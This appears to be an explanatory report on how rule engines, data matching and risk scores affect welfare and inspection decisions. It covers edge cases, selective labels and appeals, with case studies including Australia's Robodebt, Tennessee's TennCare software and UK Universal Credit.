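# Automation and officer judgement in welfare benefits and public inspection

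## What do caseworkers and inspectors decide, and which parts of the work are automated?

Governments decide an enormous number of individual cases every year. They decide whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit or food assistance, whether someone already on a benefit should keep it, which restaurants or building sites to inspect, and what to do when an inspection finds problems. In this report, "officer" means anyone who deals with individual cases for a public body, including caseworkers, assessors, adjudicators and inspectors. Software has done part of the officer's job since the 1960s, and in some agencies it now does nearly all of it.

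A tool here is any software that recommends, scores, drafts or decides in a case, whether or not it uses machine learning. Most tools are one of four kinds. A *rule engine* applies if/then rules written in advance, such as "if earnings fall below this amount, refuse". *Data matching* compares records held by different bodies, such as a benefits office and a tax authority, and flags mismatches as signs of error or fraud. A *risk score* is a number estimating how likely a case is to involve fraud, error, harm or a breach of rules. A *language-model assistant* uses the same kind of large language model as a commercial chatbot to answer questions, summarise files or draft text for an officer.

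### A benefit claim, step by step

Unemployment insurance in the United States is a useful example because Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe the process in detail in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, after shadowing adjudicators in Colorado. A person who has lost a job files a claim explaining how and why the job ended. The adjudicator then decides whether the claimant earned enough during the period that counts, and whether the job ended through no fault of the claimant's, for instance because of a layoff or because a sick relative needed care.

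The earnings question is mostly arithmetic. A rule engine can answer it if the wage records are right, and data matching can check the records against each other. Fault is harder to establish. The agency notifies the employer, who may reply that the worker quit without a good reason or that the firm dismissed the worker for cause. When the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator has to put further questions to one side or both, which can take weeks. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a claimant who mentions in passing worries about staffing and safety. The adjudicator has to notice the remark, ask about it, and judge whether the worries legally count as a good reason to quit. This skill takes a long time to learn (one Californian adjudicator still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years), and many of the Colorado adjudicators keep private spreadsheets of questions that have worked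 before.

Adjudicators can use a language-model assistant in this fact-finding step. Magesh and colleagues built one that takes the claim file, suggests topics to follow up and drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. Their trial of the assistant found no average gain in speed or quality.

How much a tool can contribute to a decision depends a good deal on the wording of the law. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the test that the US Social Security Administration applies to disability claims. An adjudicator asks whether the claimant is already working at a substantial level, whether they have a severe and lasting impairment, whether it matches one of roughly 200 on an official list, whether they could still do past work, and finally whether they could do any other work that exists in significant numbers. For the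 last question, the agency has tables, called the Grid Rules, that give "disabled" or "not disabled" for each combination of age, education, work experience and remaining capacity to work. Software could look up the answer instantly, but an officer must first judge the claimant's remaining capacity from medical evidence that is open to interpretation.

In unemployment insurance, federal and state quality teams review a random sample of decisions each quarter. Social Security adjudicators can run a draft decision through a tool that looks for about 30 kinds of quality problems. Agencies that worry about fraud use data matching and risk scores to choose which claims to investigate. A *false flag* is a claim that these methods mark as suspicious but that turns out to be in order.

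A claimant or employer who disagrees with an unemployment decision can appeal to an administrative law judge, who holds a hearing. Disability claimants can ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing at which a judge looks at the whole claim afresh, then for review by an Appeals Council, and can finally go to federal court. Judges still weigh witnesses' accounts themselves, but Glaze and colleagues report that staff at the Appeals Council work through an electronic form based on a decision tree of about 2,000 possible types of decision.

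### An inspection, from selection to sanction

Unlike a benefits claim, an inspection doesn't begin with an application. A food inspectorate with more kitchens than its staff can visit has to choose which ones to inspect. It can use a rota, complaints, an experienced inspector's sense of which places are slipping, or a risk score that ranks every kitchen in the district. On the visit, the inspector looks at the fridges, talks to the cook and decides whether a fault is isolated or habitual. A checklist on a tablet can prompt the inspector and record faults, but only those its designers listed. The inspectorate then chooses between advice, a warning, a fine and closure. A rule engine can convert a recorded breach into a fixed penalty, and a language-model assistant can draft the report. If the owner objects, someone reviews the file.

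An inspector still has to visit a kitchen to inspect it, but speeding can be enforced without an officer at the roadside. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how enforcement changed in the Netherlands. Until 1990, a police officer stopped the car, spoke to the driver and gave a warning or wrote a ticket, depending on the impression the driver made. If the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the case, followed by a court. The officer, prosecutor and court could each ask why the driver had been speeding, whether it was a repeat offence and whether it had put anyone in danger.

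From 1990, a camera photographed the speeding car's number plate, police clerks entered the data, and the computers of a central collection agency sent out a fine with no further human involvement. The amount depended only on how far the driver had exceeded the speed limit. An official looked at the case only if the driver appealed to the prosecutor. Under the old procedure, a driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing could get the fine reduced. The new law did not allow such reductions, and the agency had no staff to consider them.

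### Support or command

A tool is *decision support* if the officer can refuse its result, and *binding output* if she has no power to change it. An *override* is the officer's own decision to depart from the result, not a request for someone else to review it.

Countries differ in how far employment caseworkers can override an automated score. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a study of Australian welfare administration, describes a risk score that sorts unemployed people into bands by how long they are likely to stay out of work. The band affects what help they get and which programmes they must attend to keep their benefit. Australian caseworkers have little scope to override it, though in exceptional cases a contracted health professional can assess the jobseeker. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, caseworkers use similar scores but make the final decision.

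Formal authority does not always show how much an officer decides, though. By the early 1980s, officers handling Dutch student grants were still legally responsible for every assessment, and the computer was officially there to support their decisions. But according to Bovens and Zouridis, they did little more than press a button to accept what it proposed.

### Discretion, and where it went

These officers were losing *discretion*, the standard term in law and public administration for an officer's legal or practical freedom to choose how a rule applies to a case. The classic account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky's study of public employees such as welfare workers, police officers and teachers, who deal directly with citizens and have wide latitude over benefits and sanctions. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines, added together,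 effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

Lipsky doubted that more detailed rules would cure this. Welfare regulations in his day were encyclopedic and constantly changing, so officers could only enforce them selectively, and a thick rulebook could even make supervision harder. He also thought that discretion would survive however detailed the rules were. Some situations are too complicated to write instructions for. Others call for a response to the particular person, because the public wants compassion and flexibility from its agencies as well as impartiality. Discretion also supports the legitimacy of the system, since it gives officers self-respect and encourages clients to believe that officers can help them. But officers with too many cases and too few resources fall back on shortcuts and process people in batches, at best fairly and at worst by favouritism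 and stereotype.

Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines. Twenty-two years later, Bovens and Zouridis reported that some Dutch agencies had largely handed such decisions over. They distinguished three kinds of organisation. In a street-level bureaucracy, officers judge cases and computers at most store the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officers work through fixed electronic forms, and the software assesses much or all of the case. In a system-level bureaucracy, no officer handles an individual case unless the citizen complains or objects. The student grants office passed through all three stages. A new law in 1986 replaced its allocating officers with clerks who typed in students' forms. From about 1996 the clerks' jobs began to disappear too, because students entered their own data and the agency drew incomes from the tax authority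 and personal details from municipalities.

In their view, discretion moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into decision trees. These people have to choose a definition for every vague term, and that definition then governs every case. An administrative court rejected one such choice, on how to treat students' travel expenses.

This argument is persuasive up to a point, but a designer who takes over the officer's power to interpret the rule does not gain the officer's view of the case. The designer has to decide before the claimant turns up, and so cannot ask that claimant another question.

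Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large "decision-making factories" that apply law to thousands of similar files. It fits best where the law has an if/then form. Automation is harder where a statute only lists interests for the officer to weigh. Zouridis and co-authors later counted inspectorates and regulators among the organisations the thesis covers. Officers have not disappeared from welfare offices generally. *The Digital Welfare State* (Kersing, 2026), a qualitative study of Rotterdam's welfare system, examines how data-driven methods change the work of frontline officers there.

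### How good are officers without the tools?

The old Dutch student grants office is a reason not to idealise decisions made by officers. Its officers knew their students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. But they also decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department, who saw a student arrive by car, concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Software does not base decisions on chance observations like that. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems (an older name for elaborate rule engines) fully supported them.

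Glaze and colleagues cite a 1978 study that found wide disparities between US disability judges, apparently driven by subjective factors, and they report that such disparities persist. When the Social Security Administration examined its adjudicators' errors, it found that nearly all were inadvertent. The adjudicators had probably taken shortcuts, skipping steps that usually make no difference but occasionally do, which is close to what Lipsky would have predicted.

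Delay itself does harm. Between 2008 and 2019, most disability claimants who appealed waited more than a year, and nearly 110,000 people died before receiving a final decision. Magesh and colleagues add that, as of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%.

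Error rates are harder to establish. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates of 20 to 40% for federal workers' compensation, from a Government Accountability Office report that they date to 2008, so the estimates are a weak guide to present practice. They also say that 44% of denials in SNAP, the US food assistance programme once known as food stamps, are incorrect, but the figure measures something broader than wrong denials. Their reference is to *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, a web page of the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees the programme. An earlier version of the page gives 44% as the rate for fiscal year 2022.

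To produce the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), state reviewers check a sample of cases in which the state denied, suspended or ended a household's benefits, and USDA Food and Nutrition Service staff then check a subsample. A case counts as an error if the decision was wrong, if the notice to the household was unclear, inaccurate or late, or if the state did not follow the proper procedure. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* confirms that a faulty notice puts a case in error even when the denial was correct.

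The page for fiscal year 2023 breaks the rate down:

| Finding, fiscal year 2023 | Share of reviewed cases |
|---|---|
| Any error (the overall CAPER) | 44.5% |
| Decision itself inaccurate | 17% |
| Decision "insufficient" | 2% |
| Notice inaccurate | 18% |
| Notice not specific, clear or understandable | 15% |
| Action taken late | 13% |

The categories overlap, so they do not add up to the overall rate. On these figures, states got the decision itself wrong in about one case in six, which is far below the overall rate of 44% but still affects a great many households. The overall rate is commonly misread as the share of wrong decisions. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger campaign group, took state rates above 50% to mean that those states had wrongfully refused or cut off more than half of eligible applicants and participants. Procedural faults are a different failing, but they still matter because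 a family that cannot understand a notice may not appeal.

Even the 17% is an imperfect measure of human judgement, because it reflects a state agency's computers and letter templates as well as its caseworkers. Agencies also differ widely. *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, a table from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), puts the 2024 CAPER at 28.57% in Pennsylvania and 82.30% in Georgia, against 43.81% nationally. For households that do receive SNAP, USDA reports a separate payment error rate, which was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, counting overpayments and underpayments together. None of these figures measures officers working without software, but they show that a comparison can't assume the office a tool replaces makes no mistakes.

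### What makes a case unusual

A tool might well do better than that record on most files and still make mistakes on a particular kind. An *unusual case*, or edge case, is one with relevant facts that are missing from the tool's rules, form or data, or appear there too rarely for the tool to handle them reliably. A case is unusual relative to a given tool, so it may look ordinary to a person, and adding a question to the form can make it ordinary for the tool too.

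Suppose a hotel cleaner lives in staff housing. The hotel closes the building, the nearest room she can afford is two hours away, and she stops coming to work. The online claim form offers "laid off", "dismissed" and "resigned", so she ticks "resigned". A rule engine refuses the claim as a voluntary departure. Every entry on the form is accurate and matches her employer's record, so checking one against the other would only confirm the refusal. An adjudicator who asked why she left would learn about the housing, and would then have to judge whether losing it gave her good cause to leave.

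In the inspection example, also invented, the error is in the opposite direction. A church hall appears in the food inspectorate's files as a small occasional caterer with no complaints, and its risk score is low. Last winter its volunteers began cooking on Sundays for two hundred frail elderly people and reheating the leftovers on Mondays. The database has no field for who eats the food, and nobody has updated the record of how much the hall serves. An inspector who lives nearby and has seen the Monday queue would move the hall to the top of the inspection list.

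## How can a tool that is right on average fail on unusual cases?

A tool could get every case like the hotel cleaner's or the church hall's wrong and still have an excellent accuracy figure, because such cases are few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool decides 100,000 benefit claims. It gets 98% of the routine claims right but only 60% of the unusual ones:

| Type of claim | Claims | Accuracy | Errors |
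|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (95%) | 95,000 | 98% | 1,900 |
| Unusual (5%) | 5,000 | 60% | 2,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 96.1% | 3,900 |

The tool decides 96.1% of claims correctly overall, but a claimant with an unusual case has a 40% chance of a wrong decision, twenty times the risk in a routine case. Unusual claims make up 5% of the total but just over half of the errors.

Overall accuracy can rise even while results for unusual claimants get worse. If an upgrade raises accuracy to 99% on routine claims but cuts it to 50% on unusual ones, total errors fall to 3,450 and overall accuracy rises to 96.55%. An agency that tracked only overall accuracy would consider the upgrade a success.

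Officers might still do worse overall. Suppose that, working alone, they would get 94% of routine claims and 85% of unusual claims right. They would make 6,450 errors in total, and bringing in the original tool would reduce that by 2,550. But errors on unusual claims would rise from 750 to 2,000. Whether the tool is worth using depends on how much each error harms the claimant, which accuracy figures don't measure.

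### When the thing to be found is rare

Fraud scores face an extra difficulty because most claimants are honest. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a risk score catches 90% of the fraud but also flags 5% of the honest claims. It catches 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and flags 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones. Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flags are correct, or about 27%:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27$$

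The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fraud is. If a fifth of the claims were fraudulent, about 82% of the same tool's flags would be correct. A tool that did well on files that were already suspicious may therefore do badly when an agency runs it on everyone.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the tool is useful either. This tool makes 5,100 errors (4,900 false flags and 200 missed frauds), so it is 94.9% accurate. A tool that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate but would catch no fraud.

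The 5% false-flag rate is also an average over all honest claimants. If 4,900 of them have unusual circumstances, the tool could flag 40% of that group and only about 3% of the rest, and still produce 4,900 false flags in total.

### Where the errors come from

Sometimes the form has no field for the decisive fact. Child Poverty Action Group's *You reap what you code* (2023) gives several examples from Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Single private renters under 35 without children normally get housing support at the rate for a room in a shared home. Some are entitled to the higher one-bedroom rate, including young care leavers, people on certain disability benefits, and people who have spent at least three months in supported homeless accommodation. The online form had no question about any of these exemptions, so claimants had to know to raise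 them and an official had to apply them by hand. One 29-year-old woman who had lived in supported homeless accommodation got the lower rate and built up more than £2,000 in arrears.

Some claimants told the researchers that Universal Credit was easier to claim because it had fewer questions. But the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, had not automated one of the exemptions, although it already held the disability records needed to do so. The way software stores a case can cause the same kind of problem. New Start's *Digital Universal Credit system denying claimants support, research shows* reports that the system could not verify children in a family separately. Parents who had trouble proving one child's details could lose the payments for all their children, even though the regulations entitled them to the money.

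A tool may also test something easier to measure than what the law requires. The legal test is whether the hotel cleaner had good cause to leave, but the rule engine checks whether she ticked "resigned". Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged annual income in place of what people had earned in each fortnight. Designers choose a substitute, or proxy, because it usually gives the same answer as the legal test, so it fails mainly when someone's circumstances make the two give different answers.

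*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) examines "proxy labels" in machine learning, which are recorded outcomes that stand in for the outcome people care about. For example, an agency may want to find deliberate fraud but have records only of overpayments, which arise from honest mistakes as well as lies. A model trained on those records will partly learn to find people who make mistakes, such as those whose hours and income change every week. Training the model on more records of the same kind won't correct this.

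A tool can also fail because its programmers left out an exception in the law or coded it badly. TennCare, Tennessee's version of the Medicaid health insurance programme, serves about 1.7 million people. Around 80% of them are children, pregnant women or parents, and one standard income calculation applies to them all. Others qualify through dozens of categories, some of them very narrow. The "Pickle" category, for example, covers people who at some time since April 1977 received Social Security and Supplemental Security Income (SSI, a cash benefit) in the same month and later lost SSI. They qualify for TennCare if they would be eligible for SSI today when the agency ignores every cost-of-living rise in their Social Security since they lost it. Software can't apply that rule without a person's benefit history, which may go back decades.

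Tennessee introduced new eligibility software for TennCare, its Medicaid programme, in March 2019, and people who lost their coverage brought a class action. The judge found in the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that programming errors and design defects had stopped the software from consistently considering every eligibility category, including some for disabled people, and that it had ignored necessary information the agency already held. National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer* (2024), written by lawyers for the claimants, quotes the court's finding that TennCare knew about the problem when it closed off the SSI-related categories to disabled people who qualified. Software could handle the standard calculation perfectly, and so be right about most enrollees, even if it failed to apply any of these less common categories correctly.

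A machine learning model may fail on an unusual case because its training data contains too few similar ones. Suppose four traits matter to a claim, each occurs in one claimant in 50, and they occur independently. All four then occur together in one claimant in 6.25 million. An agency with 100,000 past files probably has no such case, and 10 million files would contain one or two. Real hardships tend to cluster, so the combination would be more common, but it could still be too rare for a model to learn from.

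Finally, circumstances or rules may have changed since the designers built the tool. The church hall's record was accurate until its volunteers started cooking on Sundays. Staff can be out of date too. In August 2021 an adviser told Child Poverty Action Group that the DWP was still refusing a client the one-bedroom rate, although the law now gave it to under-35s who, like the client, had spent three months in homeless hostels.

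### Rethinking the rule before deciding

Officers also meet cases that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, argue that officers can handle these cases better than a tool can because they can rethink the rule before deciding. An officer can notice that a case is new, ask what the rule is for, and work out where its boundary should lie. A tool applies a boundary that its designers or training data fixed beforehand. People can move the boundary later, but usually only after the tool has made a wrong decision and someone has complained. By then it may have treated thousands of similar cases the same way.

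Their clearest example is Facebook's ban on nudity. In 2008 mothers protested when the company acted against their breastfeeding photographs, and it changed the policy to allow them. Moderators then had to decide whether a picture still counted as breastfeeding if the baby wasn't feeding, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They argued about the purpose of the rule and decided which pictures to allow. The software that later took over this work removed some of these pictures because its training had already classed them as violations.

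Alkhatib and Bernstein support the argument with three case studies, on YouTube's advertising rules, online piecework and bail. In the piecework case, software often judges an answer by whether other workers gave the same one, so it can't tell an original answer from a wrong one. The case studies illustrate the argument well, but they don't measure how often officers or tools get new cases right, and only the bail study concerns a public authority. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) uses the theory in research on public caseworkers.

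Rigid officers can also fail on unusual cases. An adviser told Child Poverty Action Group about a disabled man who was getting the shared rate when he should have had the one-bedroom rate. When a colleague challenged this, officials replied that all single claimants under 35 get the shared rate. A badly coded rule engine would have produced the same answer. The officials changed their minds when the colleague pressed harder.

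This partly supports Alkhatib and Bernstein, since the officials could correct the decision as soon as someone persuaded them, while the software was harder to change. In a similar case, staff corrected the rate by hand but said the claimant would have to leave a note in his online account every month to remind them to do it again.

However, officers often fall back on the shortcuts that Lipsky described. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a study of caseworkers who allocate places in homeless services, models the typical caseworker as a decision tree at most four levels deep, and counts any departure from the tree's prediction as discretion. A departure could equally be a thoughtful exception, a mistake or favouritism. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that officials have often used discretion to discriminate. An officer's good judgement also helps only the people she deals with, whereas a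 corrected rule helps everyone from then on. Their argument therefore shows that officers can use good judgement, but not how often they do.

Some tools can estimate their confidence in each decision, so the agency can send doubtful cases to officers, as Alkhatib and Bernstein recommend. This answers the argument better than pointing to bad officers does. But Alkhatib and Bernstein worry about the cases that a tool gets wrong with high confidence. The hotel cleaner's claim could easily be one, because her form is complete and matches her employer's record. In the first worked example, suppose the tool refers 10,000 claims to officers, but only 1,000 of the 5,000 unusual claims are among them. The tool still decides the other 4,000 unusual claims, and at 60% accuracy it gets 1,600 of them wrong.

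Alkhatib and Bernstein also wrote before today's kind of language-model assistant existed, and they acknowledged that later AI might overturn their argument. A language model can read a free-text account of the hotel's closure and flag possible good cause before anyone decides the claim, so the order of events is no longer the obstacle. But someone has to give the model that account, which a form with three tick boxes doesn't collect.

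### Why agencies don't see the errors

Agencies could fix many of these errors if they knew about them. One reason they don't know is *selective labels*. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", and labels are selective when the agency learns outcomes only for cases that someone chose to investigate or inspect. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss the court date only if the judge releases the defendant.

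In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the problem as a graduate student advising a company on automating small loans. If the software would have refused someone whom a loan officer had approved, he could look up whether that person repaid, but if it would have approved someone whom the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check.

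Fraud investigation and inspection have the same gap. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) points out that a case may have no fraud finding only because nobody audited it, or because the audit missed the fraud. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes child maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is known only for calls that staff decided to take further. The church hall has a low risk score, so nobody inspects it, nobody finds a fault, and the score stays low.

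Training a tool on such records can make matters worse. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each include 200 fraudulent claims. Investigators check a random 10% of the first group and 1% of the second, and spot every fraud they check. On average, they find 20 frauds in the first group and 2 in the second. A model that treats every unchecked claim as honest will rate the first group ten times as risky, although both have the same rate of fraud. The Bayesian method in the fraud paper is meant to estimate how much fraud the records miss, but it assumes that every fraudulent case is equally likely to go undetected, which is false when investigators check some groups more than others.

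Statistical adjustment is even harder if officers acted on something the records don't contain, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses. An inspector may visit a kitchen because she noticed a smell from the street. The kitchens she visits then differ from the ones she passes by, even when their files are identical.

It is possible to work out how much remains unknown. D’Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that looks at the cases where the officer's decision hid the outcome and the tool's decision would have revealed it. In the loan example, these are applicants whom the officer refused and the tool would have approved. If they make up 10% of all cases, and both kinds of error count equally, the range of uncertainty is

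$$(1 + 1) \times 0.10 = 0.20$$

These cases could make the tool's error rate anywhere from 10 percentage points higher than the officers', if all the extra borrowers would have defaulted, to 10 points lower, if all would have repaid. A randomised trial can measure the difference between officers working with the tool and without it, but can only narrow the uncertainty about the tool on its own. The method also assumes that a decision has the same effect whoever or whatever made it.

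Benefit refusals are easier to check than fraud scores. An agency can have someone decide a random sample of refused claims again, as reviewers do for US food assistance. But a reviewer who looks only at the hotel cleaner's file will have the same information as the rule engine.

### What appeals leave out

Appeals can reveal errors, because claimants know things about their own cases that the agency does not, but the number of successful appeals can mislead as a measure of error. Only some of the people wronged appeal, and they differ from the rest. An appellant has to understand the decision, suspect that it is wrong, and have the time and confidence to fight it. Suppose one tool makes 3,900 wrong refusals and 5% of those claimants appeal successfully, while another makes 2,000 and 20% do. The worse tool produces 195 successful appeals and the better one produces 400.

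The Tennessee case shows how an agency's own procedures can hold down the number of appeals that reach a hearing. TennCare claimed that it regularly sent appeals to hearings, citing 95 appeals against loss of coverage that had gone to a hearing and received an order between January and late June 2023. The court called this evidence "tangential at best" in its October 2023 order in *A.M.C. et al v. Smith* (2023). In its 2024 opinion, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that TennCare's notices referred people to a 95-page set of regulations, omitted their right to have a case reconsidered within 90 days, and wrongly stated that the agency had considered every basis of eligibility. The agency also unlawfully denied hearings to people entitled to them. The judge wrote that claimants should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get what the law entitles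 them to.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions long refused to consider backdating a Universal Credit award if the claimant asked after the decision, although the claim form had no question about the start date. The parents of AM, a young autistic man, challenged this with help from Child Poverty Action Group. In 2022 a tribunal ruled that claimants could ask afterwards, but this helps only those who find out that backdating exists.

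Appeals also miss errors in the claimant's favour, such as overpayments the claimant hasn't noticed. Similarly, the owner of a dirty kitchen doesn't complain about not being inspected. People who give up before claiming don't appeal either. About a third of the 2.9 million registrations for Universal Credit in the year to February 2023 never led to a claim, according to Ekklesia, a British news and comment site. Some people may have struggled with the form, and others may have found that they didn't need or qualify for the benefit, but the DWP had published no explanation.

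### Breaking down the accuracy figure

The obvious remedy is to report accuracy separately for each type of case, but outsiders can rarely do this. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the systems that employment and welfare agencies use.

An agency that tries it will need a large sample. If reviewers recheck 400 random claims from the first worked example, they can expect only about 20 unusual ones. An observed accuracy of 60% on 20 claims has a margin of error of roughly 21 percentage points. Cutting that margin to 5 points would take about 370 unusual claims, which means rechecking about 7,400 claims in all. An exception that applies to one claimant in 10,000 might not appear in the sample at all, so reviewers would have to search for such cases deliberately.

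Anyone checking for these errors would also have to recognise which claims are unusual. The agency can sort its errors by age or type of benefit because it records both, but it has no record of whether a claimant lost her housing along with her job, because the form doesn't include that question. To find those errors, someone has to contact a sample of claimants and ask what happened.

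## What happened when automated rules met lives they did not fit?

Claimants, lawyers and journalists have sometimes uncovered thousands of such errors. The four cases here come from Australia, Britain and Michigan. In each, an agency relied on an often-correct guess about people's income or movements, and applied it to thousands of people for whom it was wrong.

### Robodebt

Income support in Australia depends on what claimants earn each fortnight, which they report themselves. The tax office has a record of what they earned over the year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which then paid the benefits, began checking the fortnightly reports against the annual figures, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

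According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department divided a person's annual employment income equally among the year's 26 fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported for that fortnight. If the share was larger, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

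This method assumes that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Take a woman who has no work for 13 fortnights and claims benefit, then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. While on benefit she correctly reports no earnings. Averaging gives

$$\frac{13 \times 0 + 13 \times 2{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000$$

so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. Suppose, with simplified benefit rules, that she receives A$550 a fortnight, that the first A$150 of earnings makes no difference, and that each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents:

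| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$125 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,525.

Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Someone who hid A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefit for half the year, and earned nothing in the other half, would appear to have hidden only A$500 a fortnight. But people usually claim benefit in the part of the year when they earn least, so averaging tends to put too much income into the fortnights they claimed for. It suits people with steady jobs, who are less likely to need the benefit. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later Royal Commission, adds in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it suited students particularly badly,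 because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, the department also matched its records against tax data, but compliance officers reviewed mismatches manually. They got through about 20,000 files a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). An officer who asked the woman when her job began could have cleared up the mismatch. Robodebt left her to explain it herself, possibly years later, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. In a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission called the automation "extremely rigid" because it could not depart from its business rules.

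The scheme had attracted public criticism by the end of 2016, and the department paused it in January 2017. That April the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with law and policy, and it resumed. Claimants often did better on appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous first-tier tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. But *The Automated Welfare State* reports that external tribunals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts, and says the government "gamed" the appeal system. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so the department could accept a loss in one case and keep averaging other people's income.

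In September 2019 Australia's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, and that the prime minister apologised in June that year. The judge who approved the settlement called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in the history of Australian social security. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

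The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

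Officials knew about the legal problem from the start. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, warned in early 2015 that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission. The other had misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 inquiry, so the Ombudsman's approval was weak evidence that the scheme was sound.

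### An older error made by hand

Australia's benefits agencies made a related mistake, called income apportionment. When a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights and didn't show which days the person had worked, staff spread the pay evenly over the period the payslip covered, rather than over a year. Someone who earned A$700 in the second week of a pay period might have A$350 counted in each of two benefit fortnights.

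The agencies had apportioned income unlawfully since 2003 but only became aware of this in October 2020, according to The Mandarin's *Services Australia in ombud hotseat over unlawful income apportionment*. About 100,000 actual and potential debts needed recalculating. The Ombudsman said nobody knew how many other people had inaccurate debts or had been underpaid.

This error would usually have distorted each fortnight's pay less than Robodebt did, because it shifted pay by days or weeks, whereas Robodebt could shift it by months. But the error went on for far longer, and officers applied it themselves.

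### Two paydays in one month

The UK's Universal Credit also had a problem with dates. It tops up low wages, and the DWP recalculates it for each monthly "assessment period", which starts on the same date each month. Employers report wages to the tax authority, and the software counts whatever the claimant received in the period. The design relies on monthly-paid claimants receiving one salary per period.

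The assumption that each assessment period contains one monthly salary fails when payday is close to the boundary between periods. Take a single mother whose assessment period runs from the 30th of one month to the 29th of the next, and whose employer pays her on the 30th. In 2020 she received her April salary on 30 April. But 30 May was a Saturday, so her employer paid her on Friday 29 May. Both salaries fell in the period from 30 April to 29 May, and the next period contained none because her June salary arrived on 30 June.

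The mother loses money overall because Universal Credit ignores a certain amount of a parent's earnings each month, known as the work allowance. She can't carry an unused allowance into another month. At 2020 rates, the allowance for a parent who received help with rent was £292, and each pound above it reduced the award by 63p. If her salary is £1,000 and her award before deductions is £1,400, the result is:

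| Award | One salary in each period | Two salaries, then none |
|---|---|---|
| First period | £954 | £324 |
| Second period | £954 | £1,400 |
| Total | £1,908 | £1,724 |

She loses £184, which is 63% of the unused £292 allowance, and has to get through a month on an award £630 lower than usual. This can happen several times a year, depending on how weekends and bank holidays fall.

DWP staff could see both payments and might understand why they had arrived together, but the regulations did not let them move one to another month. Four single working mothers challenged this in court, and Child Poverty Action Group represented some of them. In January 2019 the High Court ruled that the DWP had misread its own regulations, which did not require it to count both salaries together.

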